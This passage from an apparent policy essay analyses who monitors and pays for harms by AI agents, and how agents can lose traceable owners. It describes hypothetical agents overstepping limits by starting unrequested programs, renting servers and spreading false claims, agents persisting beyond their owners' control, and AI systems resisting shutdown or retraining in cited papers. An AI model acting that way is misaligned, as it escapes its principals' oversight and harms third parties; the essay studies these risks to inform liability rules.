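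If the parts firm has closed or can't pay, the operator's lawyers will turn to the developer, which earned only a monthly rent. The developer might answer that its terms made the user responsible, but the operator never accepted those terms. It would be reasonable for the developer to pay when the fault lies in the model, such as a habit of starting businesses unasked, because the developer could detect that across many customers. The firm should pay for a bad cutting speed, since it had the machine and could have tested the setting on scrap steel.

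## Whether owning the output makes anyone watch the agent

Testing a cutting speed on scrap steel would have taken the parts firm an afternoon and some metal. Whether the firm would have run the test depends on what it expected to lose by skipping it. Economists have a theory that whether owners check what they own depends on how much of the loss falls on them.

### Whoever keeps what is left

In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz asked why firms have bosses. In their example, two men lift heavy cargo into trucks. Anybody can count the cargo loaded, but they can't tell from the total how much each man lifted, so each has a reason to slack and let his partner bear part of the loss. Someone could specialise in watching them, but that person might slack too. Alchian and Demsetz's answer was to pay the workers an agreed wage and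 let the monitor keep whatever remains after costs, which makes her what economists call the residual claimant. She gains from all the slacking she prevents, so nobody has to watch her. She also needs the power to change who is on the team, because spotting a slacker does little good if she can't replace him.

The user of a rented agent is the residual claimant. The parts firm pays the developer a subscription and keeps what the agent earns beyond that. The developer collects the same subscription whether the new bracket holds or cracks, at least until customers start to cancel. Ownership rules affect how much the firm keeps, and it keeps less if any workshop may copy the control software.

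The theory works for the loaders because a slacking loader costs the monitor money. But a blade that shatters in somebody else's workshop costs the parts firm only what its customers or a court make it pay. Some bad behaviour even adds to the residual. If the agent falsely tells customers that a rival's brackets failed a safety test, the firm sells more brackets.

### What watching is worth

Suppose that an unwatched agent has a 10% chance of doing serious harm over a year. For $5,000, the firm can have an employee read the agent's logs and test its settings, which cuts the chance to 2%. If the harm happens, the firm loses $20,000 in ruined steel and cancelled orders, and strangers lose $200,000. These invented numbers illustrate how far the firm's interest can differ from everyone else's.

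A firm that cares only about money will monitor if

(p − q) × (L + D) > C

Here p is the chance of a harmful act without monitoring, q is the chance with it, L is the firm's own loss, D is the damages it expects to pay if the act happens, and C is the cost of monitoring.

If the firm owns everything the agent makes and never pays damages, D is zero, and monitoring saves the firm 8% of $20,000, or $1,600 a year on average. That is much less than the $5,000 monitoring costs. If the firm has to compensate everyone in full, monitoring saves it 8% of $220,000, or $17,600 a year on average, which is well above the cost. Monitoring saves the firm and the strangers together the same amount, so full liability leads the firm to the choice they would make as a group.

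Ownership can still affect whether a firm monitors its agent. A firm whose own loss exceeded $62,500 would monitor even without liability. In closer cases, a firm that expects to pay $45,000 in damages will monitor if its own loss is $20,000 but not if it is $15,000. Ownership has the opposite effect when the harmful act is profitable. If the lie about the rival's brackets brought in $30,000 before anyone complained, a firm that never paid damages would lose an average of $2,400 a year by preventing it, plus the cost of the employee's time.

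The model assumes the firm knows the chances. After seeing one agent behave well for a month, the owner of the parts firm might guess 1% when the truth is 10%. If she thought monitoring would cut that 1% to 0.2%, monitoring would look worth only $1,760 to her, even under full liability.

### Defendants nobody finds and defendants who cannot pay

With these numbers, the firm monitors only if it expects to pay at least $42,500 in damages for a harmful act. A rich firm whose victims can seldom prove whose agent hurt them will monitor only if its chance of being traced is above about 21%. A poor firm whose victims can always identify it, but can never collect more than $30,000, would gain only $4,000 from monitoring, so it doesn't monitor.

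Lawyers call the poor firm judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) uses the term for individuals and companies that can't fully pay what they legally owe. Such a party has no financial reason to prevent the part of the harm it could never pay for. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan) distinguishes this problem from that of defendants who sometimes escape liability. A lack of assets caps liability, while a chance of escape reduces expected liability in proportion.

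| The firm's position | Damages it expects per harmful act | What monitoring is worth to it | Does it monitor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never liable | $0 | $1,600 | No |
| Victims always find it, and it can pay in full | $200,000 | $17,600 | Yes |
| Victims find it half the time, and it can pay in full | $100,000 | $9,600 | Yes |
| Victims always find it, and it can pay $80,000 | $80,000 | $8,000 | Yes |
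| Victims find it half the time, and it can pay $80,000 | $40,000 | $4,800 | No |

The last firm would still have enough reason to monitor if it had only one of its two weaknesses. A small business that runs agents on rented servers could easily have both.

The two weaknesses have different effects as the possible harm grows. Suppose the agent could do $2 million of damage to strangers instead of $200,000. A firm able to pay would now monitor even if victims could trace the damage to it only about 2% of the time. A firm with $30,000 in assets would still gain just $4,000 from monitoring, so it would take no more care to prevent $2 million of damage than to prevent $30,000. Courts can in principle make up for defendants who escape by charging the others more, for example four times the harm if one in four is caught, but a larger judgment makes no difference to a firm that couldn't pay the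 original one.

Negligence gives a small firm a slightly stronger incentive to monitor than strict liability does. If courts regard a firm that monitors as careful and never make it pay, monitoring removes its whole liability instead of four-fifths of it. For a firm with $40,000 that victims could collect, monitoring is worth $5,600 under negligence and $4,800 under strict liability, so the firm monitors only under negligence. This advantage depends on courts being able to tell who monitored, and it isn't enough to persuade the firm with $30,000.

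A legislature could instead require anyone who uses a risky agent to hold enough assets or buy insurance. Shavell's *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2005) finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care if insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and to weaken it if they can't. In the example, an insurer with access to the agent's logs could offer the firm up to $16,000 off its premium for monitoring. An insurer without access would charge the same whether or not the firm monitored, so the firm would again gain only its own $1,600 from monitoring. Shavell also warns that both requirements may keep out people with few assets whose activity is worthwhile.

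### Whether the developer or the user should check

Whether the developer or the user can monitor the agent with less effort depends on the fault. The developer can build one safeguard against the model's recurring faults for all its customers, while the user is better placed to test brackets and settings. Developers' contracts now leave most of the checking to the user.

Suppose the developer could add a safeguard that costs $1,000 per customer and halves the chance of a harmful act. The user's monitoring still costs $5,000 and removes four-fifths of whatever risk remains.

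| Who checks | Cost of checking | Average harm in a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $22,000 | $22,000 |
| The developer | $1,000 | $11,000 | $12,000 |
| The user | $5,000 | $4,400 | $9,400 |
| Both | $6,000 | $2,200 | $8,200 |

It is best for both the developer and the user to check, but splitting the damages evenly doesn't achieve that. The developer expects to pay $100,000 for each harmful act, so it adds the safeguard. The user then faces a loss of only $120,000, and monitoring makes that loss only four percentage points less likely. Monitoring would therefore save the user $4,800, too little to justify it, so the user stops. The total cost is $12,000, which is worse than if the user had paid all the damages and the developer had done nothing.

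A user who bears all the damages monitors the agent. It would also pay the developer $1,000 for the safeguard, which would save it another $2,200, but only if it could tell a good safeguard from a useless one. A twelve-person firm probably couldn't. A better rule would make whichever company skipped its own check pay the damages. Each company would then find its check worth the cost, although a court would have to work out which check could have caught the fault.

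All of this assumes the user can pay. If the parts firm has only $30,000, it won't monitor under any of these rules, and the developer is the only company with enough money to make liability effective. A developer that expected to pay could require customers to buy insurance or test the agent's work before using it. Developers rarely do this now because they seldom pay for mistakes their customers miss.

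### Parent companies and pollution

A firm can also make itself judgment-proof on purpose. The owner of the parts firm could set up a subsidiary with $1,000 in the bank to run the agent, take all the profits as its shareholder, and let the subsidiary go bankrupt if the agent hurt someone. She would avoid most of the liability. In 1998, the US Supreme Court made something like this easier for companies that owned polluting plants.

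The federal Superfund law makes the "owners or operators" of toxic sites pay to clean them up. Federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay for a subsidiary that couldn't. Some made the parent pay if it had actually controlled the subsidiary, others if it merely could have, and the rest only if it had abused the corporate form, for example by fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected the first two tests. It held that a parent was liable only if it had abused the corporate form or had operated the polluting facility itself. Ordinary supervision, such as appointing directors and approving budgets, was not enough.

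Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used the ruling as a natural experiment. It gave parent companies better protection in regions that had used a broad test and changed little elsewhere. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, with an average of 2.8 plants each. They compared plants that used the same chemicals or belonged to the same parent. In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others.

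Looking for the cause, Akey and Appel found that the affected plants cut back by 15% to 17% on changes to equipment and production processes that reduce pollution. The plants' output and workforce didn't change measurably, so higher production doesn't explain the increase in pollution. The increase was concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries, which were the most likely to leave a cleanup bill unpaid.

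The parents owned their subsidiaries and kept the profits both before and after 1998. But the amount they might have to pay for the damage changed, and the plants then took less care. This is close to the model's comparison between a firm that only owns and a firm that also pays for damage.

The comparison with agents is closest for a company that puts an agent into a thinly funded subsidiary. It is weaker elsewhere, since a plant's operators know what it emits and must report it, whereas nobody at the parts firm knows about the second program. The ruling also had no detectable effect on pollution control through better record keeping, procedures and maintenance schedules. These resemble monitoring an agent more than installing new equipment does, which is a reason not to expect the ruling's other effects to carry over to agents. Perhaps these measures are cheap enough that plants take them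 anyway.

The tests that the Supreme Court rejected suggest how to treat developers. If courts ask whether a company actually controlled an agent, the company has a reason not to supervise it, but that reason disappears if they ask whether the company could have controlled it. A developer that runs an agent on its own servers can always stop it, so it would rarely avoid liability under the second test. The main estimate doesn't show which test produced more care, because it pools plants from regions that used each test.

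### Texas drillers and compulsory cover

Texas did the opposite with its oil and gas companies. A driller is supposed to plug a well when it runs dry, but a bankrupt driller leaves it open, and such "orphan" wells can pollute groundwater. In June 2001, the state passed a law requiring drillers to have financial cover for damage beyond what their own assets could pay for. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), private insurers based the premiums on each driller's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage.

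The requirement took effect in March 2002, and each firm had to comply at its next annual licence renewal. The state had assigned the renewal months, so firms couldn't choose theirs. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) could therefore compare the output of firms that already had cover with that of firms still waiting to renew. For accidents and abandoned wells, it mainly compared the periods before and after the requirement, with neighbouring Louisiana as a check.

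In the year the rule took effect, 28% of the smallest fifth of drilling firms left the business, up from 16.5% the year before, while the rate for the largest fifth stayed at about 7%. The smallest 80% of firms produced about 5% less. Boomhower found that departing firms abandoned 65% fewer wells per lease. Violations of water protection rules fell by about a quarter, and blowouts (uncontrolled bursts of oil or gas from a well) fell by 69% relative to the number of working rigs, or by 51% after adjusting for changes in Louisiana over the same years.

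The drillers had always kept the profits from their wells, but that had not made the small ones careful. Large drillers, which had more to lose in a lawsuit, barely changed their behaviour, as the judgment-proof theory predicts.

Part of the improvement came from bad drillers leaving, not from drillers becoming more careful. Most of the lost production went to larger firms with better records. A similar rule for AI agents might simply price out firms like the parts firm, which would be good only if their agents do more harm than good. Insurers would also find agents harder to price, because a driller's record of violations goes back years, while a developer can replace the model behind an agent every few months. Texas also knew who operated each well, because drillers needed a licence, and the law would have done little about wells that nobody could link to a company.

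Selling a well is another way for a company to avoid these costs. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026) describes a study by Sarah Armitage, Boomhower and Catherine Hausman of well transfers in four states between 1992 and 2023. Valuable companies often transfer old, low-yield wells to smaller firms with less money. Transferred wells are five percentage points less likely to end up plugged, which costs $22,000 to $180,000 for a typical well. Some of these transfers may happen only because the buyer has lower running costs. Still, a company could also hand a smaller firm an ageing agent that earns little but has access to many customers' systems, and a program is much easier to transfer than a well.

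### Agents too fast to supervise

In *Governing AI Agents*, the law professor Noam Kolt (2026) doubts that rewards, monitoring and penalties, the usual ways of managing human agents, will work on artificial ones. A bonus does not motivate a program that pursues whatever goal its training gave it, and giving the program a financial interest would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Much of the harm also comes from incompetence rather than disloyalty, such as when a customer service agent is asked an unfamiliar question and gets the company's policy wrong. Penalties have the same weakness as rewards, and switching an agent off may be expensive if a business depends on it, or difficult if the agent resists.

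Most of these points concern the agent's incentives, but the incentives in the model apply to the firm. The firm cares about money, so it doesn't matter whether the agent does. The objection still matters if nobody is responsible for the agent, or if the firm wants to stop the agent and can't.

Kolt's argument about monitoring is harder to answer. Agents can work faster and on a larger scale than any person can follow, and some of their work, such as running an online shop, is hard to judge even afterwards. Kolt cites other legal scholars on how awkward it is to ask people to supervise systems designed to outperform them. In the model, these difficulties either raise the cost of monitoring or make it less effective at reducing risk. If keeping up with the agent cost $20,000 a year instead of $5,000, monitoring would not be worth it even under full liability.

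Liability would still affect whether the firm uses the agent at all. An unwatched agent in the example causes $22,000 of harm a year on average. An owner who never pays damages counts only $2,000 of that, and will run an agent that earns $10,000. An owner who pays in full will turn it off or give it less to do. Some limits also work no matter how fast the agent is. If the firm's bank had refused any new recurring payment until a person approved it, the agent could not have rented the second program's server unnoticed.

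Kolt thinks using AI systems to monitor other AI systems is promising but risky, because the monitor can fail in the same ways as the agent and people may come to rely on it too much. Even a weak monitor can be worth buying if it is cheap. Suppose one costs $500 a year and prevents only a tenth of the harmful acts. It would save a firm with full liability $2,200, so that firm would buy it, but it would save a firm that only owns the output $200, so that firm would not. Even if AI makes monitoring much cheaper, somebody still needs a reason to pay for it. The greater danger is that a firm buys a weak monitor and then gives the agent more freedom than the monitor justifies.

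Kolt also points out that monitoring finds problems without preventing them. The parts firm would learn of the second program within about a month, from the server charge on its bank statement. That is soon enough to prevent a year of bad contracts, but too late for an operator whose hand is crushed in a press in the first week. Cancelling the subscription might not stop the program either, because it runs on a different company's server. Alchian and Demsetz's boss could replace a slacker, but an owner who can't stop a program has less control, however much of its income she keeps. If California's allegations are true, OpenAI learned of its agents' break-in only from the victim.

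### When the agent is better than the checker

Fagan expects oversight to fade for a different reason, because it will stop being useful. In his example, a company prepares tax returns with software that reads the tax code and updates its own advice. Today the directors might have tax specialists check the changes. Once the software is better than the specialists, Fagan thinks the directors could do their duty by making sure it stays better, perhaps just by confirming that it is up to date. Similarly, accountants aren't expected to check a pocket calculator's sums by hand. He accepts that people will still be needed wherever they remain competitive, including at monitoring.

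The model partly supports him. Suppose the agent improves until an unwatched one does something harmful only 1% of the time, and monitoring cuts that to 0.2%. Monitoring is then worth $1,760 to everyone together, which is less than it costs, so the firm is right to stop. But an agent this reliable will probably get more important work, where a mistake does more damage. If strangers could lose $2 million, monitoring is worth $16,160 and the firm should resume it, but only a firm that could pay more than $605,000 in damages would have enough reason to. As agents become more reliable and more powerful, small firms may stop watching them well before it is safe.

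Comparing the agent to a calculator is also misleading, because a sum has one right answer and a calculator can't open an account with a cloud company. An agent could design better brackets than anyone at the parts firm and still do something its owner would never have agreed to. She can notice that by reading her bank statement, even if she knows nothing about brackets. She can also test a cutting speed on scrap steel without being the better designer.

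Agents may also produce more than people can check. Suppose a software company orders its developers to double their output using AI. The number of code changes doubles, and the share that the company later reverses stays the same. That would give some support to the view that quality holds up as people check less of the work.

It would be less encouraging for people outside the company, because bad changes would double along with the output. A company reverses a change when someone there notices a fault and cares about it, so reversals measure the company's own losses better than harm to others. A change that slows the company's website will probably be reversed within a day, but one that quietly exposes customers' addresses could stay for years.

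## Agents that no person can be shown to own

The second program could outlast the firm that started it. Suppose the parts firm closes, its owner dies, and somebody throws away the bank statements. As long as the commissions cover the server rent, the program keeps signing up workshops. An heir may well own it, but she doesn't know that and nobody else can prove it. An injured press operator has no one to sue, the tax authorities have no one to bill, and no known owner loses money when the program makes a mistake.

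### How an agent loses its owner

Fagan describes three ways an agent can end up with no provable owner. A builder can lose track of an agent that carries no identifying information. One agent can start another without leaving a record. Or a person can deliberately hide their connection to an agent, to avoid paying tax on its earnings or to escape claims from people it injures.

An owner who deliberately conceals his ownership still directs the agent and takes the money. Fagan's example is a program that prepares simple tax returns. If its hidden owner pays no tax on the fees, he can charge less than the known owner of an identical program, and customers who don't care who owns the program will move to the cheaper one. Honest owners then have a reason to hide too.

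*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) considers agents that run on blockchains, which are shared digital ledgers that many computers maintain so that no single operator can switch a program off. Such an agent keeps working if its owner dies, loses the digital keys that control it, or belongs to an online collective whose members drift away. With nobody correcting it, over time it does whatever keeps it funded. Hu and Fangting compare it to a domestic animal gone wild. Free-ranging cats kill between 1.3 and 4.0 billion birds a year in the United States because they are good hunters, not because anything is wrong with them.

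People may also come to depend on an agent. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) gives the example of a community that trusts a particular AI to settle a certain kind of dispute and keeps using it after its owner has gone.

Few agents today could keep running without a human operator. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that current agents depend on one for computing power and tools, though they think agents that pay their own running costs could appear soon. In Spore.fun, an experiment that began in 2024, agents hold their own digital wallets, issue tokens to raise money for running costs and start successor agents, according to Hu and Fangting. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) objects that a wallet only automates payments, since whoever runs the servers can still shut the agents down. That is true of the second program, which rents an ordinary server,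 but less true of an agent that runs on a network with no single operator.

### What the risk of loss does to builders

Suppose an agent would be worth 100 to its builder if she kept it, and there is a 10% chance that she will lose it. On average it is worth 90 to her, so she won't build it if it costs 91. If she never thinks about losing it, she counts the full 100 and builds it. Fagan uses these numbers to argue that an unexpected loss doesn't discourage building, so the law can give a stray agent to someone else.

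Even when builders expect losses, the risk deters them most from building agents that are barely profitable. If an agent is worth 100 and costs 91 to build, any chance of loss above 9% stops the project, but at a cost of 50 the chance would have to exceed 50%. A cheap precaution can also keep the project profitable. If the builder could pay 5 for a tag that always brought the agent back, she would clear 4 after paying 91 to build it.

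The owner may still buy too little protection for other people. If a stray agent would do 500 in damage to strangers, the tag saves 60 on average, 10 for her and 50 for them. She would pay 20 for it only if she expected to have to cover the strangers' losses, and they can't claim against her if nobody can tell the agent was hers.

### A fox, a sea lion and a forgotten wallet

If the builder doesn't keep a stray agent, Fagan would usually give it to whoever takes control of it first. Law students learn this rule of first possession from *Pierson v. Post*, a New York case of 1805. Post and his hounds were chasing a fox across unowned land when Pierson, who could see the chase, killed the fox and carried it off. The court decided for Pierson because a hunter gains title to a wild animal by bringing it under his control, not by chasing it. The majority feared endless quarrels if anything less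 than control were enough. Judge Livingston dissented. He thought hunters did the public a service by killing foxes, which he considered pests, and that few people would keep hounds if a bystander could take the fox at the last moment.

A captured wild animal can also become ownerless again. In *Mullett v. Bradley* (1898), a New York court held that the owner of a sea lion had lost his title because the animal escaped into the sea and a fisherman caught it about two weeks later. But courts let an owner keep an escaped animal that he recaptures quickly.

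American law also distinguishes lost property from mislaid property. A twenty-dollar bill that someone drops on a restaurant floor is lost, and it generally belongs to the finder. A wallet left on a table is mislaid, because the customer probably put it there and may remember where. The restaurant's owner looks after it for her and may eventually own it if she never returns. In *Benjamin v. Lindner Aviation* (1995), a mechanic found money hidden inside the wing of an aeroplane, and the Iowa Supreme Court treated it as mislaid and gave it to the aeroplane's owner. A finder who was trespassing usually gets nothing.

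Fagan classes most untraceable agents as lost, since a builder who can't trace her agent can't come back for it.

### Who would get a stray agent

Fagan starts with the agent's location. Suppose an employee of a start-up builds an agent on the company's own servers and then leaves, and the agent later starts another that carries no record of its origin. If nobody outside the company could reach those servers, the new agent almost certainly began there, and the company owns it by accession. The company is also best able to deal with the agent, because it can turn off the power or remove the drives even if it can't read the code.

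Once the agent has moved to a public cloud, where thousands of customers share the same provider's machines, its location is little evidence of where it came from. Fagan would give the agent to the first party to gain decrypted access, meaning the ability to read and run its code. Such access is easy to verify, much as the majority in *Pierson* wanted, although he leaves open a rule that rewards hot pursuit. He expects specialists to unlock agents and sell them to businesses that can use them. Several specialists might chase the same agent, and all but one would waste their effort. Fagan accepts this waste if the gain from having an owner is larger.

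Some agents would cost more to unlock than they are worth, and others do harm, so nobody would want to own them. Fagan proposes that governments or charities offer a bounty to whoever first captures or eliminates such an agent. He sees no advantage in declaring that all stray agents belong to the state, because the state would still have to catch them, without competitors to make it hurry. The government can also compete for the bounty, and if it wins, it doesn't pay. The government may also be the best owner of a few programs, such as one that prepares free tax returns for people on low incomes.

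### Problems with capture

Breaking into a cloud server to capture an agent would probably be a crime today, because American law punishes people who enter a computer without authorisation. Cloud contracts forbid it too. Fagan acknowledges this and suggests that legislators permit the capture of untraceable agents. The exception would be hard to write, because a captor can't be sure that an agent has no owner until she has got in and looked. If she then finds the parts firm's name on the account, she has broken into somebody's business. A court could require her to publish a notice and get permission first. That would protect owners, but the agent would then go to the first person to apply rather than the first to capture it.

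The first person to capture an agent may be the one most likely to misuse it. Fagan expects a captor to improve the agent or sell it to someone who will, but it could also be valuable to a thief. The second program, for example, holds the workshops' contact details, their payment arrangements and the firm's cutting settings. Unlike a dead fox, a captured agent can do harm because it goes on working for its captor. A hidden owner could also use the rule to get a clean title by pretending to discover his own agent.

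Whether the captor takes on the agent's debts affects both whether anyone captures it and whether the people it injured are paid. Suppose the second program is worth $20,000, owes an injured operator $50,000 and would cost $5,000 to capture. If the captor takes it free of its debts, she gains $15,000 and the operator gets nothing. If she must pay the whole debt, she would lose $35,000, so she leaves the program running. If she owes only what the program is worth, the operator gets $20,000 and she loses the $5,000 capture cost, which a small bounty could cover. The last rule seems best, and it also removes the hidden owner's profit from a staged capture.

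Bounties can encourage people to produce more of what the government wants to remove. In 1902 the French colonial government in Hanoi paid a bounty for dead rats, with the tail as proof. Officials later noticed live rats without tails, and found people breeding rats for the money. Copying software is far easier than breeding rats, so a bounty for each agent could produce thousands more untraceable agents. To limit this, a government could pay once for each family of related agents, and only for agents that someone had already reported for doing harm. It would also refuse to pay anyone who had helped make them, though it could seldom prove who made an untraceable agent.

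### Keeping an owner attached

Capture matters less if agents rarely lose their owners. Arbel and colleagues call tying each AI action to a human "thin" identification, and compare it to the rules that make banks check who their customers are. *How to Count AIs* opens with an imagined household whose AI assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' agents to speed up the internet connection. Three months later the FBI arrives because one of the agents had used a defence contractor's network, but nobody can work out which one.

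Such a link could take several forms. *Law at the Speed of AI* surveys proposals that include labels showing that an agent took part in an activity, real-time logs, and identifiers like those of registered businesses. Kevin Werbach, a legal scholar, proposes registering agents in tiers and recording each one's function, its responsible deployer, the data it may use and how autonomous it is. Deployers would get legal protections as an incentive to register.

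*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a national system in China in which a person proves her identity once, then links each of her agents to it by registering the agent's cryptographic key. If one agent starts another and both share the same connection to their tools, the new agent inherits the link automatically. The design is meant to keep a small business accountable without showing its legal name to every platform its agents use. It would cover many cases where one agent starts another, but it might not cover the second program, which set itself up on a server elsewhere.

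Elsewhere the link between agent and person is weaker. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no technical standard covers the whole chain from the person who gives an instruction to the last agent that acts on it, and the United States has no federal law on AI identity. Arbel and colleagues expect too few people to register voluntarily. An agent's identity is also unreliable if the check on the person behind it is weak. Hu and Fangting imagine a future technical standard that requires every blockchain agent to have a human owner and a named heir, and conclude that the strongest attack on it would be to fabricate a human.

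Cloud companies could help because an agent has to run somewhere. At present a host in the United States risks liability mainly if it knowingly helps with something illegal, which gives it little reason to look. A legislature could make hosts confirm that a reachable person stands behind each account, and pause any program whose account holder doesn't answer repeated notices. The host wouldn't have to work out which programs were agents. Like the restaurant owner with the wallet, it would hold the program for a time in case someone could prove a claim. This seems a better model for the cloud than the fox hunt, because the host can act without breaking into anything and the delay gives an heir time to come forward. The rule wouldn't reach programs on home computers, in countries without it, or on networks that no company runs. For those, Hu and Fangting expect outsiders to rely on quarantine,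 with websites delisting the agent and issuers of digital money freezing its funds.

Lawmakers could also stop people from giving up ownership of a dangerous agent. An owner can normally abandon an old chair by leaving it out with the intention of not taking it back, but the law can forbid abandoning hazardous property. In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey* (1986), a bankrupt company had left behind contaminated waste oil, and its trustee wanted to abandon the site because cleaning it up would cost more than it was worth. The US Supreme Court held that a trustee can't abandon property in breach of state laws that protect the public from identified hazards. Many places also punish people who abandon animals.

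Under a similar rule, an owner's duties would continue until she shut the agent down or transferred it to someone able to answer for it. This would defeat the scheme Cowen worried about, in which a person renounces an agent to avoid tax but keeps benefiting from its services. The rule can still be enforced only if there is a person to enforce it against, as Texas discovered with wells whose drillers had gone bankrupt.

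| Rule | Owner loses the agent by accident | One agent starts another without a record | Owner hides on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to gain control owns it | Gives it a new owner, good or bad | Gives it a new owner, good or bad | Owner may stage a capture |
| Registration | Leads back to the owner | Works if the link passes down | Works only if others refuse unregistered agents |
| Duties on hosts | Holds the agent for a claimant | Leads to whoever opened the account | Makes a false identity necessary |
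| No abandonment | Owner still answers for it | Covers it if the owner can be traced | No effect until somebody finds him |

### Letting the agent own property

Under all these rules, an agent keeps nothing. Its owner takes its earnings, and a captor would take both the agent and the earnings. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, think this will become dangerous once AI systems are as capable as people and have goals of their own. A company would want to switch off or retrain a system whose goals differ from the company's, and the system would want to prevent that so it could still achieve its goals.

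They describe the conflict as a game with made-up payoffs. If humans and an AI leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000. If one attacks and the other doesn't, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Attacking gives a higher payoff whatever the other side does, so both attack, and both end up worse off than if neither had. A peace treaty wouldn't help, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it and perhaps nobody to sue.

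Small contracts could change the incentives. An AI might develop a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. In the model, each exchange gives each side 3, so after 1,667 exchanges each has more than the 5,000 it could have seized. This works only if the AI can keep what it earns, and today its owner may take the proceeds and break any promise to share them. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, as companies can. They think a bare right not to be switched off would do less, because people would give something up and get nothing in return, so an AI would expect them to withdraw it.

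The calculation depends on how long the trade lasts. Salib and Goldstein do not discount future gains, and suggest that doing so would only mean more exchanges were needed. That is true only if the discount is small. If there is a fixed chance after every exchange that trade ends for good, the expected total from trade is 3 divided by that chance. It exceeds 5,000 only if the chance is below 0.06%, and above that no number of exchanges is enough. Bigger gains from trade would raise this threshold, but nobody yet knows how big they would be. Mutual attack also remains stable in their model, since a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. This is one reason they would grant the rights early, as a signal that people intend to cooperate.

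They accept that an AI with money could become powerful enough not to need people. To prevent this, they would attach duties to the rights. An AI could not improve its own abilities without human oversight or invest in weapons or political influence, and it might have to record what it used its computing power for. Fines would depend on how much a breach helped the AI gain that kind of power, even if the breach had not yet harmed anyone.

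The case for these rights is strongest if conflict is almost certain without them, as the model assumes. The second program is nowhere near capable enough for such a conflict. While people can still find an agent and stop it, letting it keep its earnings would give its owner less reason to watch it and would let it buy its own servers. People could get the safety these rights are meant to provide by switching the agent off instead.

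Some proposals would make it harder to switch an AI off. *Against Coercion* (2026) would give an AI permanent ownership of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and of the computing resources it needs to exist. A host could then hardly shut down a dangerous program without taking its property. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) answers the general worry that AI rights could prevent a shutdown by arguing that courts already resolve conflicts between rights and could do the same here. That could work if officials were able to pause the agent before the hearing, since an agent can do a lot of damage before a court hears the case.

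### Companies without members

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued in 2014 that existing company law might let an agent get most of the benefits of property without any new rights. As Fagan explains the method, a person forms a limited liability company, signs an operating agreement that makes the company do whatever a particular program decides, and then withdraws as the company's only member. The company can own property and make contracts, and the program controls the company.

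It is doubtful that such a company would last, because it would soon reach the 90-day limit on companies with no members. Fagan points out that the uniform act many states follow doesn't list this limit among the rules an operating agreement can't change, so a founder might be able to override it. New York's statute allows 180 days or another period that the agreement sets. A judge could still decide that legislators meant these periods for companies looking for a new member, such as after a death, rather than for companies meant to have none.

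Arbel and colleagues propose a company that AI systems would run but identifiable humans would have to own. Each official act of this "A-corp", such as a contract or payment, would need a digital certificate to have legal effect. Investigators could trace every certified act to the owners, who could be held responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. The AI managers would also have a reason to obey the law, because paying damages would use up money the company needs for its goals.

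Argentina's government has gone further, sending its Congress a bill on May 29, 2026 to create "Automated Companies" that would be run entirely by AI agents, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026). Farrell Pearson (2026), in *One AI, two AI, red AI, blue AI*, reports that human shareholders would be optional and that President Javier Milei considers limited liability essential for such companies. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that an AI chief executive facing bankruptcy would presumably do anything to avoid it, because it has no money of its own to lose and no body to imprison.

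### The slave's fund

Roman law let slaves run businesses, although they were legally their masters' property and couldn't own anything themselves. A master could give his slave a fund, the *peculium*, to manage as if it were the slave's own, but the master still owned it. Under the *Institutes* of Justinian, people who traded with the slave could sue the master up to the value of the fund, plus anything the master had taken out of it for his own benefit. A master who had ordered the deal, or had put the slave in charge of a shop, owed the whole debt.

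The legal philosopher Ugo Pagallo has suggested a digital *peculium* for robots. Suppose the second program holds $20,000, the parts firm has withdrawn $15,000, and the program owes its customers $50,000 for work it never arranged. The customers could recover $35,000, the fund plus the withdrawal, or the full $50,000 if a court decided that "raise profits" was an order to run this business. The firm wouldn't gain by emptying the fund, since customers could still recover the money it withdrew. Its owner could also use agents without risking everything she had, which might persuade a cautious person to admit that an agent was hers.

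The Romans used the fund for business debts, but when a slave injured someone, the master had to pay for the harm or hand over the slave. A modern version that covered injuries would need a minimum fund or insurance, because otherwise an owner could give a dangerous agent $100 and owe no more than that for any injuries it caused.

### Who would be left to pay

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017) that making AI systems legal persons would create this problem on a large scale. Legislators can give legal personality to almost anything, so they asked whether legislators should give it to machines. People could let an electronic person take the blame for what they had arranged. An electronic person could also violate someone's rights by itself, leaving the victim to sue a defendant with nothing to pay with and no fear of punishment.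 They thought these harms outweighed the very uncertain moral interests that personhood might protect in a machine.

Something similar has happened with organisations that states created. Governments set up the International Tin Council to steady the price of tin. In 1985 it ran out of money and left very large debts. Its creditors sued the member states, but in 1989 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected the claims because the council was a separate legal person.

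Salib and Goldstein would answer that an AI with property has something to lose and something a court can seize. That is a good answer if the AI has substantial assets, but whoever sets it up can decide how much to give it, and an AI with few assets protects them best from liability. The A-corp is less open to this objection because a known human stands behind it, although its owners would pay only if they could have prevented the harm. Argentina's version requires no shareholders, so the objection applies to it in full.

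Personhood doesn't solve the tracing problem either. Fagan points out that an AI that owned itself could start hidden agents to collect its payments and avoid its debts. Rajagopalan, in the abstract that Marginal Revolution reprinted, concludes that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient and that the question is how to enforce the law against somebody.

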